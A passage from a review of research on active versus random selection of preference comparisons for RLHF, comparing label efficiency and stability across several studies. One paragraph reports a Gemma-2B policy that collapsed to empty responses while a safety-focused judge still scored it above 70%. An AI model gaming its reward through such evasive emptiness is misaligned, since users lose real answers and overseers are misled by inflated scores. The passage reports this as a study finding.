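With GPT-5 as the judge, active selection was clearly worse than random selection. It left Qwen2.5-7B no better than the starting policy, while random selection improved it modestly, with little variation between runs.

### When policies collapsed

Oh and colleagues found the clearest benefit of active selection in Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. With the Beaver judge, choosing comparisons at random lowered the model's general capability by 9.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15.90, while active selection did not lower it. The large standard deviation suggests that random choice occasionally causes a large loss. The figures would fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing.

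Policies that collapse can still have a high win rate. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, but the win rate was above 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, so a judge focused on safety may rate it above a real answer. This is a more extreme version of the evasiveness that red-team data can encourage.

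Active selection did not reliably prevent such failures. Average capability fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. One of those three was Llama-3.2-3B trained on general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, where random choice caused no loss. Each combination was run only three times, so a single collapse can decide which method looks safer.

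Active selection took 181 seconds per round and random choice took 9, which is the 20.2-fold difference mentioned earlier. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify. That is reasonable when the judge is a language model that answers quickly, but less so when people do the judging. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries. At that rate, a batch of 64 comparisons takes more than five hours, so three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if it even slightly reduced the number of labels needed.

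### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure success. Suppose a reward model gains one point of accuracy each time the number of labels doubles. A method that needs 33% fewer labels than random choice would then be only about 0.6 points more accurate with the same number of labels, because each of its labels is worth about 1.5 random ones. Gleave and Irving's accuracy figure for the same size of model had a margin of error of three points across five runs with the full dataset, so they could easily have missed a reduction in labels as large as BAL-PM's.

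The strength of the pretrained model is a weaker explanation. Oh and colleagues argue that modern language models already know most of what they need, so almost any sample of their responses is enough to steer them. But when Melo and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of seven billion, the larger models made better predictions and the saving from choosing labels stayed at 31% to 33%. A reward model may also need more detail about people's preferences than a policy needs to change its style.

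Similar selection rules can perform differently depending on the pool of candidate responses. Melikidze and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large predicted gap, and their rules produced better reward models and policies than random choice did, matching or beating earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data. Their responses came from 30 language models in 12 families, so a large predicted gap often reflected a real difference in quality. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, both responses came from one policy, which also estimated the gap between them. Its responses probably differed less, and its estimates had no independent check.

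Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got a much larger gain even though all the responses came from one policy. They trained a separate reward model with several output heads and used the uncertainty in its scores to help choose which responses to compare. After fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy did as well on 1,000 held-out prompts as a policy trained in the standard way on 200,000 labels. The prompts covered subjects such as writing, coding and science, and were a random sample from a collection used in normal chatbot training. A reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels and judged the results.

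The choice of comparisons explains only part of this tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses, while Asghari and colleagues updated both the policy and the reward model after every batch. They also added a small positive constant to the training signal for each response. Without it, policies trained online improved for a while and then got sharply worse. If the collapses that Oh and colleagues saw have a similar cause, a change to the training method may prevent them with less effort than active selection.

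Asghari and colleagues also took the prompts in random order and collected one comparison on each, so uncertainty affected only which responses were compared. In the Reddit experiments, the algorithm chose the prompt as well, so it could select the same post repeatedly. Choosing only the responses prevents this and keeps every kind of prompt in its normal proportion, although the chosen responses may still be unusual.
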